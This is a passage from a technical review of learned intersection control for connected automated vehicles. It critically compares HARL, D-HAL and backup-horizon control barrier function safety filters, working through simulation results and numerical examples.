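|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 0 | 185 | 6.6 s | 8.1 s | 13.8 s |
| 900 | 0 | 688 | 10.4 s | 8.3 s | 15.7 s |
| 1,200 | 11 | 996 | 8.7 s | 8.0 s | 19.3 s |

Vehicles crossed 33 to 55 percent faster under HARL than under the signals, and used less fuel. In heavy traffic, HARL saved 10.6 s but had 11 collisions an hour, whereas there were none under the signals at any flow.

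With eight incoming lanes, the heavy flow is 9,600 vehicles an hour, of which only 1,920 are CAVs. If every collision involved a CAV, HARL had one collision for about every 175 CAVs, and SAC alone had one for every two. SAC alone is therefore a very weak baseline. HARL's improvement over it is real, but mostly shows that the extra parts of the system fixed a policy that performed very badly.

In medium traffic, HARL's vehicles oddly took longer to cross than they did in heavy traffic, and the standard deviation of their crossing times was 15.2 s, larger than the average. This would happen if, for example, 95 percent of vehicles crossed in 7 s and the other 5 percent took 76 s. Some vehicles probably got stuck while others flowed past. Li and colleagues do not explain the result or give a range across repeated runs, so it could also be peculiar to one run.

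They tested only one mixture of traffic, so the results do not show whether collisions rise or fall as CAVs replace human drivers. With more CAVs, more vehicles could react to the table, but more would also be learning at the same time, and copies of the same policy would meet more often.

### The rule that holds the speed

HARL also contains a rule that is not learned. If a vehicle's new reservation would conflict with another vehicle's, the vehicle ignores the action its policies propose and keeps its speed, which preserves its earlier slot. A vehicle that has just entered the controlled area has no earlier slot, so it waits for an assignment at the next step.

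This rule alone could prevent many collisions, because it blocks the speed changes that would disrupt a workable crossing order, whatever the policies have learned. HARL has both the rule and the two levels, so the results do not separate their effects. Li and colleagues describe the SAC comparison only as the model without the hierarchical mechanism, and do not state whether it kept the rule, the reservation table or the penalties for forecast conflicts.

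It would have helped to test plain SAC with the rule and HARL without it. Another useful test would be to run the trained system with the upper policy's output set to zero, to see whether the push forward improves safety or only saves time.

Lifshits and colleagues did run a test of this kind, replacing their central network's broadcast with random numbers or zeros. Their experiments also suggest that the two-level structure does not explain all of the system's performance. The final system, trained first with one learning vehicle and then with three, had no collisions in 100 episodes. The same kind of two-level system, with the same four-number broadcast, succeeded in only 80 percent of episodes when trained in a single stage. HARL could owe part of its results to similar details of training.

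Holding speed does not guarantee safety in mixed traffic either. Suppose a human-driven car is 30 m from a conflict point and moving at 12 m/s. It will clear the point after 2.9 s, and a CAV 33 m away at 10 m/s will arrive 0.4 s later. If the driver slows to 9 m/s, the car will occupy the point from 3.3 to 3.9 s, which covers the CAV's whole slot. The CAV would hit the car if it held its speed, so it has to brake. Such cases might account for some of the 11 collisions in heavy traffic, but the published figures do not break the collisions down by cause.

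### What "adversarial" means in this literature

In most research on adversarial training for driving, the adversary tries to make the policy fail so that the policy encounters difficult situations before it is used on the road.

The opponent can be another car. In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (2021), two self-driving cars go straight through a T-intersection while an adversary turns left. The researchers froze the two cars' policies and trained the adversary for 101 episodes, rewarding it for causing collisions and, separately, for forcing cars off the road. They then retrained the two cars with the adversary present.

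The opponent can also interfere with the vehicle itself. In *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer*, Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues (2019) trained vehicles to cross a roundabout while an adversary altered their inputs and outputs to lower the total reward.

The simplest version is a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. A purely hostile opponent may learn to create situations of little practical use, and some researchers have moved away from this version. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, 2019) used a partly competitive game and found that its adversary captured meaningful disturbances better and led to better driving. Fan, Wei and colleagues (*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025) also use a general-sum game, in which the two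 sides' gains and losses need not cancel out. They argue that existing methods train policies against short-sighted attacks and leave them unprepared for more strategic ones.

HARL has no such opponent. "Adversarial" refers to the opposite tendencies of two policies in the same vehicle, and both get their best reward when the vehicle crosses without a conflict. Li and colleagues report that the policies' rewards had a strong positive correlation during training, whereas in a zero-sum game one would have fallen as the other rose. They suggest that the effects of opposing actions cancel out in the averages, so the reward curves mainly reflect changes in traffic. Because each point on the curves averages 10,000 iterations, the correlation cannot show how often the policies oppose each other within a single encounter.

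Training against an opponent gives some reason to expect a policy to withstand unusual or aggressive driving, but HARL's training does not, because it includes no search for the policy's weaknesses.

"Adversarial" can also refer to generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces artificial data and a discriminator learns to tell it from real data, so each improves by competing with the other. *A distributed multi-vehicle pursuit scheme* uses several such networks to generate frequent rewards for vehicles chasing other vehicles. These replace the Bellman update, the usual method of estimating future reward, which sets the value of a situation to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next situation.

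### D-HAL and the case against discounted reward

D-HAL, the 2023 system by the same researchers, also gives up the Bellman update and uses networks called discriminators. These learn to predict conflicts and collisions from recorded examples, and the policy learns from their predictions rather than competing with them. Li and colleagues describe D-HAL as a learning framework that is not reinforcement learning.

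One of their reasons is that the narrow bands of good actions keep shifting. They also argue that the exact sequence of actions on the approach hardly matters compared with when the vehicle arrives and how fast it crosses. For example, a vehicle can cover the last 95 m before the crossing zone in 10 s by driving steadily at 9.5 m/s, or by going slowly at first and faster later. A method that passes discounted rewards back through every step therefore does a lot of unnecessary work distinguishing between sequences with the same outcome.

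D-HAL controls each vehicle in the preparation zone, which runs from 100 m to 5 m before the stop line. Every 0.2 s, a policy shared by all vehicles sets each vehicle's acceleration. In the crossing zone that follows, the vehicle keeps a constant speed.

The "immediate" discriminator judges one action at a time. It consists of three predictors: whether the action will produce a conflict in the reservation table at the next step, whether the vehicle will be the one that has to yield, and whether it will be the one with priority. Li and colleagues call a conflict active for the vehicle that has to yield and passive for the other one. Three rules decide which is which:

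1. If the conflict is new, the vehicle that was due to clear the point first keeps its priority, even if its own braking caused the conflict.
2. If the conflict already existed and the vehicles are on neighbouring arms of the intersection, the one on the right has priority.
3. If the conflict already existed and they are on opposite arms, the one going straight has priority.

The "final" discriminator predicts whether the vehicle will eventually collide in the crossing zone. During training, once the outcome is known, the program attaches the same label, collision or no collision, to every action on the approach. An action taken 8 s before a collision counts as much as one taken just before it. This removes the need for a discount factor, but it also gives the collision label to actions that had nothing to do with the collision.

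### A vehicle that has to yield

The policy learns by minimising a loss, a number that measures how bad an action is. Write *a* for the acceleration, *p* for the predicted probability of a passive conflict, *q* for that of an active conflict, and *c* for that of a final collision. The loss is

β(1 − p)(1 − q)(a_max − a) + (1 − β)c[p(a_max − a) + q(a − a_min)]

The part before the plus sign rewards acceleration when there is no conflict. The rest applies when the final discriminator predicts a collision. It favours acceleration for a vehicle with priority and braking for one that must yield.

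The weight β equals γ(d − d_min)/(d_max − d_min), where *d* is the distance to the stop line and γ is another weight, not a discount factor, that falls during training. β shrinks to zero as the vehicle approaches the crossing zone, so avoiding conflicts becomes more important than saving time. Li and colleagues write that γ begins near 1, but their list of settings gives an initial value of 0.2.

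Suppose a CAV is 43 m from the stop line and another CAV is approaching from its right. With γ at 0.2, β is 0.2 × 38/95 = 0.08. The possible accelerations run from −4 to +4 m/s², and the discriminators predict *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.8. The loss then works out at about 2.97 + 0.58*a*, which gives:

- 5.30 for full acceleration,
- 2.97 for keeping the same speed,
- 0.65 for full braking.

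Training therefore shifts the policy towards braking in this situation. For the vehicle on the right, *p* and *q* are reversed and the loss is lowest at full acceleration.

With fixed predictions, the loss is linear in *a*, so an extreme action always minimises it. A moderate action can have the lowest loss because the predictions also depend on the action. Suppose braking at 1 m/s² is enough to reduce *q* and *c* to 0.1 each. The loss is then 0.40, compared with 0.59 for braking at 4 m/s² with the same predictions, because the harder braking only adds delay.

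The loss is less helpful when four vehicles arrive together and each has another on its right. Every vehicle then has an active conflict with one neighbour and a passive conflict with another, so *p* and *q* both equal 1, and the acceleration and braking terms in the brackets add up to the same total for every action. The efficiency term contains (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which is zero in this case, although Li and colleagues write that this term will encourage the vehicle to accelerate appropriately.

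An inconsistency elsewhere in the design may supply the missing incentive to accelerate. The program combines the predictors as if the labels for active and passive conflicts add up to the label for any conflict, which cannot exceed 1. This assumption fails when a vehicle has both kinds of conflict, so the combined values of *p* and *q* stay below 1 and a small incentive remains. The final discriminator can also learn that some actions lead out of the deadlock. The published explanation does not show which of these effects, if either, resolves such cases.

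### Safeguards outside the learned policy

As in HARL, fixed rules provide some of the protection. An action mask blocks any action that would cause a new conflict in the table and makes the vehicle keep its previous speed instead. The mask checks several steps ahead and allows temporary conflicts when two vehicles are swapping places in the crossing order. Another rule makes a vehicle keep its speed if it has no conflict and is already moving fast enough.

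There is also a check at the entrance to the crossing zone. The policy suggests a crossing speed, and the vehicle enters only if it can keep that speed without a conflict. Otherwise it waits in the preparation zone for another suggestion. In a simulator where vehicles move exactly as predicted, this check should prevent nearly all collisions in the crossing zone, even with a poor policy. A poor policy would instead cause more vehicles to stop and trips to take longer.

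The check also makes the training results harder to interpret. The policy's loss fell to zero after about 2 million steps, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that vehicles were crossing without collisions. But if the check was active during training and stopped every collision, the final discriminator would have learned to predict *c* = 0 everywhere, and the safety part of the loss would have disappeared whatever the policy did. It is unclear from the paper whether this happened.

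The mask depends on all vehicles being CAVs with the same policy. Each vehicle can then predict what the others will do over the next few steps by running the policy for them, and update its table to match. Human drivers do not follow the policy, so predictions about them would be guesses. Li and colleagues tested D-HAL only in traffic made up entirely of CAVs, so its results cannot support any claim about mixed traffic.

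### Results with only CAVs

The tests took place in SUMO at a four-way intersection with separate lanes for left turns, straight traffic and right turns. Each test lasted 10,000 simulated seconds, with uneven traffic that changed over time. The passing ratio is the share of vehicles that got through. Travel time runs from the start of the preparation zone to the end of the crossing zone. The paper gives the highest flow as 900 vehicles an hour, presumably a typo for 9,000.

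| Vehicles per hour | Passing ratio, D-HAL | Passing ratio, SAC | Travel time, D-HAL | Travel time, SAC | Travel time, DCL-AIM | Vehicles that stopped, D-HAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 | 100% | 89.1% | 9.1 s | 8.1 s | 12.5 s | 2.7% |
| 7,200 | 100% | 82.0% | 9.3 s | 8.1 s | 13.6 s | 4.5% |
| 9,000 | 100% | 72.4% | 15.3 s | 8.1 s | 27.0 s | 16.5% |

The SAC vehicles took about 8.1 s at every traffic flow. At the maximum speed of 15 m/s, a vehicle covers 120 m in 8 s, roughly the length of the trip. These vehicles therefore seem to have driven through at nearly full speed however much traffic there was, and their passing ratio mostly measures how often they did so without colliding.

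The rewards for SAC may explain some of this. A vehicle gained 100 points for crossing and lost 100 for a collision. It also lost 1 point per step if the table showed a conflict and 0.2 if it did not. If a step lasts 0.2 s, going immediately earns more on average than waiting 3 s during a conflict whenever the collision risk is below 7.5 percent. Under the rewards that Lifshits and colleagues use, that threshold is about 4 percent. HARL's upper policy had a heavier penalty relative to its bonus, so a stricter reward might have produced a safer SAC policy.

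The passing ratio also differs from HARL's collisions per hour. A vehicle that did not get through may have crashed or been stuck behind others, so the 10.9 percent of SAC vehicles that failed in light traffic is not a collision rate.

DCL-AIM is a more informative comparison because, like D-HAL, it blocks conflicting moves by rule. All vehicles got through under DCL-AIM, the signals and the first-come-first-served rules. Only the two standard actor-critic methods, SAC and TD3, failed to get every vehicle through. This suggests that explicit rules account for most of D-HAL's safety. Learning more plausibly explains its shorter trips, which took 27 to 43 percent less time than with DCL-AIM.

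D-HAL also needed fewer training steps, 3.3 million compared with 8 million for the reinforcement learning methods. In heavy traffic, its vehicles formed groups in the same lane without being instructed to, and left larger gaps between them than ordinary platoons do, so crossing vehicles could pass through. Vehicles turning left settled into repeating sequences of three or four. The main drawback was fuel use. In light traffic, a vehicle used 47 ml on average, compared with 21 ml under longest-queue-first signals, because the policy adjusted its speed so often.

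### Follow-up work

The D-HAL paper does not show whether replacing discounted reward improved on HARL. Li and colleagues do not cite HARL or include it among the seven methods they tested. Comparing the published results would not answer the question either, because the two experiments use different lanes, shares of human-driven vehicles, distances for timing a trip and measures of failure.

Both papers include longest-queue-first signals as a baseline, which allows a rough comparison of speed. HARL reduced crossing times by 33 to 55 percent relative to the signals, and D-HAL reduced travel times by 31 to 37 percent. But HARL's times start 30 m before the stop line and D-HAL's start 100 m before it, so D-HAL's figure includes an extra 70 m of road on which there was less time to save.

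No one appears to have independently replicated either system. Lifshits and colleagues cite neither, although their 2026 system also divides the decision between two levels. HARL's result in traffic that is 80 percent human-driven most needs repeating, with and without the rule that holds the speed, and with several shares of CAVs.

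## Filters that correct unsafe actions while driving

In HARL and D-HAL, fixed rules that override the learned policy seem to prevent many of the collisions. A safety filter is a separate component that does the same job. It checks each action the policy proposes against a model of how the vehicles move, and changes the action if it could lead to a collision. If the check is sound, the vehicles stay apart even when the policy is badly trained or was trained on a different road, and the policy only affects how quickly they get through.

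### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three ways to keep a policy from carrying out unsafe actions. Suppose a policy would accelerate at 2 m/s², but only accelerations between −6 and −1 m/s² are safe:

- Masking removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses, so it has to pick something between −6 and −1.
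- Replacement lets the policy choose and swaps an unsafe choice for a safe action that need not resemble it, such as full braking at −6.
- Projection swaps the unsafe choice for the nearest safe action, which is −1.

If a policy gives "go" a probability of 70 percent, "hold" 20 percent and "brake" 10 percent, and going is unsafe, a mask sets "go" to zero and scales the other two up to 67 and 33 percent. Masking works best with a short list of actions because the filter has to check every action in advance, whereas a replacement filter can check just the one the policy proposes. By these definitions, the "action mask" in D-HAL is a replacement method, because it lets the policy choose and then substitutes the previous speed.

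Replacement filters are often called shields. Krasowski and colleagues describe an early version from 2018 in which the policy ranks several actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. If none of the ranked actions is safe, the shield picks a safe action at random. The work needed to build this shield grows exponentially with the number of possible traffic states, so it suits only small problems.

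Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two standard control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated drone, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds each. All three methods kept the system safe throughout training. Without them, the algorithms still broke the safety limits after learning had levelled off. On the drone task, replacement gave the highest average reward and intervened least. Neither task involved a second agent, so the ranking may not hold in traffic, where a sudden switch from accelerating to full braking also affects the cars behind.

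### Control barrier functions

Projection filters for vehicles often use a control barrier function (CBF). This is a function *h* of the traffic state that is nonnegative when the state is safe, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle minus a required clearance. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that in every state at least one available action satisfies

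dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from danger, *h* may fall quickly. At *h* = 0 it may not fall at all. A vehicle that starts in a safe state and always satisfies the condition therefore never leaves the safe states.

Since computers act in steps, filters often use a discrete version, which Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020), in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, write in the form

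h(next) ≥ (1 − λ) h(now)

with λ between 0 and 1. If *h* is 20 m and λ is 0.1, the distance may shrink to 18 m in the next step and to 16.2 m in the one after that, but never below zero.

The filter finds the smallest correction by solving a quadratic program (QP), which minimises the squared difference between the executed and the proposed action, subject to the condition on *h* and the limits of the brakes and engine. For example, a car moving at 5 m/s will be 5.2 m from a stationary car at the next step. With steps of 0.1 s and λ = 0.1, it may cover at most 0.52 m in the step after that, so its speed may not exceed 5.2 m/s. If the policy proposes an acceleration of 3 m/s², which would give 5.3 m/s, the filter reduces it to 2 m/s². It does not change a proposal of 1 m/s².

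A quadratic program can also be used only to test actions, not to correct them. In *Spatial-Temporal-Aware Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2022) solve one for each action on a short list, mask the actions for which it has no solution, and trigger an emergency stop if no actions remain.

### Why looking one step ahead can fail

Suppose a car is driving at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) towards a stationary car and can brake at up to 6 m/s². It needs v²/2a = 16.1 m to stop. With λ = 0.1, the condition lets the distance between the cars shrink by up to a tenth in each step of 0.1 s. The car covers 1.39 m per step at full speed, so the filter accepts that speed until the gap falls to 13.9 m. This is 2.2 m less than the car needs to stop, so even with full braking it will hit the other car at roughly 5 m/s.

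To keep satisfying the condition from that point, the car would have to decelerate at 13.9 m/s², more than twice what its brakes can deliver. The QP therefore has no solution, and the filter's guarantee does not cover what it does next. The filter lacks recursive feasibility, the guarantee that if a safe action exists now, the filter will also find one at every later step. By the definition of Ames and colleagues, the distance between the cars is not a valid CBF here, because some states count as safe but leave the car no acceptable action.

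A smaller λ makes the filter act sooner. With λ = 0.04, the condition takes effect at about 35 m and never requires braking harder than 5.6 m/s². But it limits a car 5 m from the obstacle to 2 m/s, even though the car could stop in that distance from 7.7 m/s. A car that enters the controlled area at 13.9 m/s, 20 m from the obstacle, can still stop, but the condition allows only 8 m/s there, so the QP again has no solution. Zeng and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and feasibility.

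Another remedy is to add a second condition that keeps the first from requiring more braking than the car can deliver. *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) identifies cases in which this works. However, the added condition can conflict with the others and may then need a further condition of its own.

For a single obstacle on a straight road, the filter can use h = gap − v²/2a, which subtracts the braking distance from the gap. Full braking then always satisfies the condition. At an intersection, the routes curve and both vehicles are moving, so no formula this short gives the remaining gap, and the filter has to simulate the braking.

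### Checking a braking manoeuvre to standstill

Ames and colleagues describe a general method in which the designer picks a fixed evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and defines *h* as the smallest safety margin that would occur during it. Under mild conditions, this *h* is a valid CBF even when the brakes and steering have limits. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, explain how to run such a filter online by simulating the manoeuvre, called the backup policy, from the current state. They found that with a good backup policy, the set of states the filter treats as safe can come close to the largest possible set. One method can compute that largest set exactly, but Krasowski and colleagues report that it becomes infeasible for systems with more than four state variables; a common model of a single car has five.

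*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that a backup CBF is a projection method because it returns the safe action closest to the proposed one. Model predictive shielding and a method called gatekeeper also simulate a backup, but they are replacement methods because they choose only between the proposed action and the backup.

A standard backup CBF simulates a fixed length of time and must end in a set of states already known to be safe. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, avoid both requirements with a backup-horizon CBF (BH-CBF), which simulates until every vehicle has stopped. It works as follows:

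1. The filter predicts what will happen if a vehicle carries out the action under test for one step, after which all vehicles brake as hard as they can while steering along their routes.
2. At each predicted step, it measures the gaps between the vehicles and from each vehicle to the edges of its lane, and subtracts the required clearances of 10 cm and 2 cm.
3. The smallest result for each pair of vehicles or lane edge is its backup value, B.
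4. The filter accepts the action if B(next) ≥ (1 − λ)B(now) for every pair and lane edge.

At 50 km/h, the prediction covers at most 26 steps, or 2.6 s. In the example with the stationary car, a gap of 25 m now counts as about 8.9 m, because braking takes the other 16.1 m. With λ = 0.1, the filter starts to act at a gap of 30 m instead of 13.9 m. With λ = 0.5, the value Xu and colleagues used in most of their tests, it starts at about 18.9 m. The car can still stop in both cases.

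The filter is recursively feasible: if braking to a standstill is safe at the start, an acceptable action exists at every later step. The filter accepts an action only if it leads to a state from which braking to a standstill is still safe. Braking itself meets this condition, because one step of it leaves the rest of the manoeuvre unchanged. The prediction needs no specially designed terminal set, because nothing moves after the last vehicle has stopped.

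BH-CBF treats vehicles as rectangles, whereas many earlier filters use circles. A circle around a car 4.6 m long and 2 m wide is 5 m across, so two cars passing in neighbouring lanes could appear to overlap.

The filter also acts much later than a reservation table. In the earlier example, two cars approach a conflict point at 10 m/s from 30 m and 33 m away. The table detects the conflict immediately. The filter doesn't need to intervene until roughly the last 10 m, because each car can stop in 8.3 m, and it leaves the crossing order to the policy.

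### Splitting one condition between two vehicles

The gap between two vehicles depends on what both of them do. Xu and colleagues let each vehicle compute its own correction instead of having a central computer choose both actions together. At each step, every vehicle makes a single broadcast of its position, heading, speed, steering angle and route before computing its correction.

Both vehicles calculate the same two braking predictions from these data, and therefore the same gap at each future step. Suppose the smallest gap is 3.1 m. Subtracting the clearance of 0.1 m gives a backup value of 3.0 m, and with λ = 0.5 the vehicles must preserve at least 1.5 m of it. They can use the other 1.5 m to drive less cautiously than the braking predictions assume. If one vehicle has a 70 percent share of this distance, its action may bring it up to 1.05 m closer to the other than braking would, and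 the other vehicle's action may bring it up to 0.45 m closer. If both use their whole share, the remaining gap is 1.6 m, which is the clearance plus the required 1.5 m.

The larger share goes to the vehicle that has more distance to cover before it reaches the other. Write *f* for how far ahead of a vehicle the other one is (zero if it is behind) and *g* for the same distance from the other vehicle's point of view. The first vehicle's share is

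(f + 4.6 m) / (f + g + 9.2 m)

When one car follows another with their centres 10 m apart, this formula gives 76 percent to the rear car and 24 percent to the front one, which would gain little from a larger share because it is moving away. Any two shares that add up to one are safe, so the formula affects only how freely each vehicle may drive.

Both vehicles must also measure their movement in the same direction, along the shortest line between their predicted rectangles. An earlier method gave each vehicle half of the budget but tested each vehicle's action against the other's braking prediction. These tests do not guarantee the gap when both vehicles depart from their predictions at once.

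Since the vehicles do not exchange their planned actions, the filter rejects some safe combinations in which one vehicle uses more than its share and the other uses less. The split also does not decide which vehicle goes first. Two CAVs in mirror-image positions have equal shares, and if they run the same deterministic policy, their corrections will mirror each other. The filter keeps them from colliding but may leave them both stopped at the crossing, which it counts as safe.

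The exact conditions are not linear, so a quadratic program (QP) can only approximate them. The filter solves the QP, checks the answer against the exact conditions and, if it fails, repairs it up to three times. If the answer still fails, the vehicle falls back to braking along its route, which always meets the conditions. The average computing time per step rose only from 3.3 to 8.0 ms as the number of vehicles grew from 2 to 50, assuming that each vehicle has its own processor. A central version took longer than the 100 ms available once there were 20 vehicles.

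### Using the backup value as a reward

Xu and colleagues tested BH-CBF in four stages, all in simulation. The first three used maps of a real roundabout and a real intersection without traffic lights, both in Aachen, Germany, with 16 vehicles on the roundabout and 12 at the intersection. Every vehicle was a CAV that followed a random route and started a new one after reaching its exit. They measured collisions per kilometre driven by all vehicles together, counting contact with a lane edge as a collision and a collision between two vehicles as two.

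In the first stage, Xu and colleagues used MAPPO without a filter to train 30 policies, ten for each of three safety rewards. The first reward penalises a low time to collision, the time until two vehicles would touch if they kept their speed and direction. The second penalises violations of the one-step condition, as Xu and Alrifaee (2026) had proposed in *Beyond Safety Filtering*. The third penalises an action if braking could no longer keep the vehicles safe afterwards, or if the action reduces the backup value too quickly.

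| Safety reward | Collisions per km, training map | Collisions per km, unseen map | Vehicles per second, training map | Vehicles per second, unseen map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| One-step CBF | 0.71 | 1.61 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| BH-CBF | 0.05 | 0.59 | 1.05 | 0.91 |

The BH-CBF policies had one collision every 20 km on their training map and got nearly as many vehicles through as the others. The one-step reward used the same distance measurements as BH-CBF but hardly improved on time to collision, so BH-CBF's benefit came from looking further ahead.

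Much of that benefit disappeared on the other map, where the BH-CBF policies had a collision every 1.7 km. They still did better than the other policies, but much of what they had learned about avoiding collisions was specific to one road. The reward also made them drive more slowly. By the end of training they averaged 38 to 40 percent of the speed limit, compared with 47 to 51 percent for the other policies.

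### Filters on unsafe policies

For the second stage, Xu and colleagues deliberately used bad policies by taking the ten time-to-collision policies after a fifth of their training. They ran each policy on both maps with a series of filters and no further training. Each filter had 60 one-minute runs, for a total of 14 hours of driving summed across vehicles.

In the table, a run loses the guarantee if the simulated braking would violate a safety margin at any step. A fallback is a switch to full braking when the filter finds no acceptable correction or, with shielding, when it rejects the proposed action. Xu and colleagues do not report fallbacks for the one-step filters.

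| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Fallbacks per 1,000 vehicle-steps | Vehicles per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.87 |
| One-step, simplified lanes | 1.22 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.75 |
| One-step, BH-CBF geometry | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.91 |
| One-step, circles for vehicles | 0.47 | 60 of 60 | – | 1.04 |
| One-step, smoothed polygons | 0.38 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.91 |
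| One-step, exact convex shapes | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – | 1.12 |
| Backup CBF, fixed horizon | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| BH-CBF, central computer | 0 | 0 of 60 | 7.4 | 1.21 |
| BH-CBF, one filter per vehicle | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

The one-step filters prevented between 12 and 82 percent of the collisions. Every remaining collision followed a step in which the QP had no solution, as in the example of the car that brakes too late. With most of these filters, the vehicles mainly hit lane edges instead of each other, so these figures are not rates of crashes between cars.

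In two comparisons, Xu and colleagues tested the look-ahead and the geometry separately. When they kept the exact rectangles but checked only one step ahead, the vehicles had 0.61 collisions per km. When they kept the look-ahead but rounded the vehicles' shapes, there were no collisions, though the filter fell back to braking about twice as often.

Splitting the budget by the older method also produced no collisions, but 4 of its 60 runs lost the guarantee. Vehicles in those runs avoided collisions only because they did not have to rely on braking at the wrong moment.

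Model predictive shielding is the most informative competitor to BH-CBF. It uses the same braking prediction, never lost the guarantee, and let almost as many vehicles through. The two differ mainly in how often they fall back to full braking, which averaged one step per vehicle every 1.5 s under shielding and every 30 s under BH-CBF. Looking ahead until the vehicles stop therefore explains why there were no collisions, while projection makes the driving less abrupt.

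A filter with a valid proof should have no collisions in this test, because the simulator moves the vehicles by the same equations the filter uses to predict their motion. The zero collision counts confirm that the program behaves as proved, but they are not evidence that real vehicles follow those equations.

The filters also increased traffic flow from 0.87 to about 1.2 vehicles per second, because a vehicle that collided had to start again on a new route. BH-CBF had no collisions at any of four values of λ from 0.1 to 1. Only λ = 0.1, which makes the filter act earliest, noticeably reduced the flow, to 1.02 vehicles per second.

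### Training with the filter in place

A policy that always runs behind a filter has no incentive to become safer, because the filter corrects the dangerous actions it proposes. In the third stage, Xu and colleagues tried to train policies to learn from these corrections. They continued to train the ten unsafe policies on each map with a filter between the policy and the simulator, and penalized them whenever the filter changed an action, with larger penalties for larger changes.

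MAPPO recorded the proposed action instead of the executed one, so the filter was effectively part of the policy's environment. Corrections need a penalty because the filter turns many unsafe proposals into the same executed action. Without the penalty, those proposals would all earn the same reward, and the policy would not learn that a reckless proposal is worse than a slightly unsafe one. Krasowski and colleagues likewise found that penalising corrections gave the highest rewards and the fewest interventions in their experiments.

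During this training, vehicles using the BH-CBF filter had no collisions in any of the 20 runs. Without a filter, they had 2.29 collisions per km with the time-to-collision reward and 0.96 with the BH-CBF reward. This matters if a policy is to keep learning in real vehicles, where collisions during training would be real.

Xu and colleagues then removed the filter to see what the policies had learned. Collisions had fallen from 0.89 to 0.04 per km, while flow had risen from 0.86 to 1.02 vehicles per second, so the policies had not reduced collisions by stopping the vehicles. Training without a filter, on the time-to-collision reward alone, reduced collisions only to 0.59 per km. Shielding again matched BH-CBF, at 0.04 per km. Xu and colleagues do not explain why the same policies on the same two maps start at 0.89 here and at 1.39 in the second stage. The later tests were longer, which may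 account for some of the difference.

The rate of 0.04 collisions per km also does not show that the policies can handle unseen roads, because each policy had by then trained on the map where it was tested. One collision every 25 km is still far too many to go without the filter. When the filter was turned back on, it changed 6.1 percent of the actions, down from 13.7 percent.

### The comparison with recorded drivers

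The fourth stage used drone recordings of human drivers at the same roundabout. Xu and colleagues selected 112 stretches of video that showed only cars and vans, with 1,264 vehicles driving 115 km in total. They replaced each vehicle with a simulated CAV that entered at the recorded time, place and speed and followed the same route. The policies had completed the third stage of training on this roundabout, and each CAV ran the BH-CBF filter.

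| | Human drivers | CAVs with BH-CBF |
|---|---|---|
| Median travel time | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Vehicles that stopped before entering | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Median jerk (root mean square) | 0.94 m/s³ | 3.66 m/s³ |

The CAVs had no collisions and never touched a lane edge. The median trip was 14 percent shorter, but jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was about four times as high, so passengers would have had a rougher ride. Neither the reward nor the filter penalised jerk.

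About 90 percent of the time saved came before the vehicles joined the ring. Human drivers entered ahead of a circulating car half the time when it was 3.9 s away, while CAVs did so when it was 1.4 s away. Xu and colleagues attribute the CAVs' shorter gap partly to the radio link, since a CAV has data on where the circulating vehicle is going, while a human driver has to guess.

The CAVs also did not have to give way, because the filter contains no traffic rules and accepts any entry from which all vehicles could still stop in time. In one published example, a CAV enters close in front of a circulating vehicle, which has to brake from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s. The human driver in the recording had waited 5.4 s at the same spot. Some of the saving therefore comes from ignoring the right of way, and the experiment does not show how much would remain if the CAVs had to respect it.

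The test used recordings of human traffic but included no human drivers, real or simulated. A circulating vehicle brakes for an entering CAV because the circulating vehicle is also a CAV with the same filter. A human driver circulating at 8.8 m/s, 1.4 s from the merge point, would be about 12 m away from it. After a one-second reaction time, the driver would have 3.4 m left, but stopping takes 6.5 m even when braking at 6 m/s².

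### Assumptions that fail in mixed traffic

Xu and colleagues state that the guarantee assumes every vehicle moves exactly as the model predicts. It also assumes that the vehicles start in a state from which they can all still brake safely, and that this remains true whenever another vehicle appears. Finally, it assumes that all vehicles are CAVs that cooperate and exchange data reliably and without delay.

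No real vehicle matches the exact model, whoever is driving. If a wet road reduces the available braking from 6 to 4 m/s², a car at 50 km/h needs about 24 m to stop instead of 16 m, and a filter that still assumes 6 m/s² would accept unsafe speeds. The guarantee also covers only the positions at each step, and a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m between steps. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) extends the backup approach to systems whose motion is uncertain, but not to the shared budgets that BH-CBF uses.

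Delayed messages would cause problems even if every vehicle were a CAV, because the two shares of a budget are compatible only if both vehicles calculate them from the same data. At 50 km/h, a position that is 0.1 s old is wrong by 1.4 m, almost the whole budget in the example above. Lost messages can be as serious. When Zhang, Han and colleagues switched off communication in a test where a car ran a red light, the share of runs without a collision fell from 94 to 44 percent.

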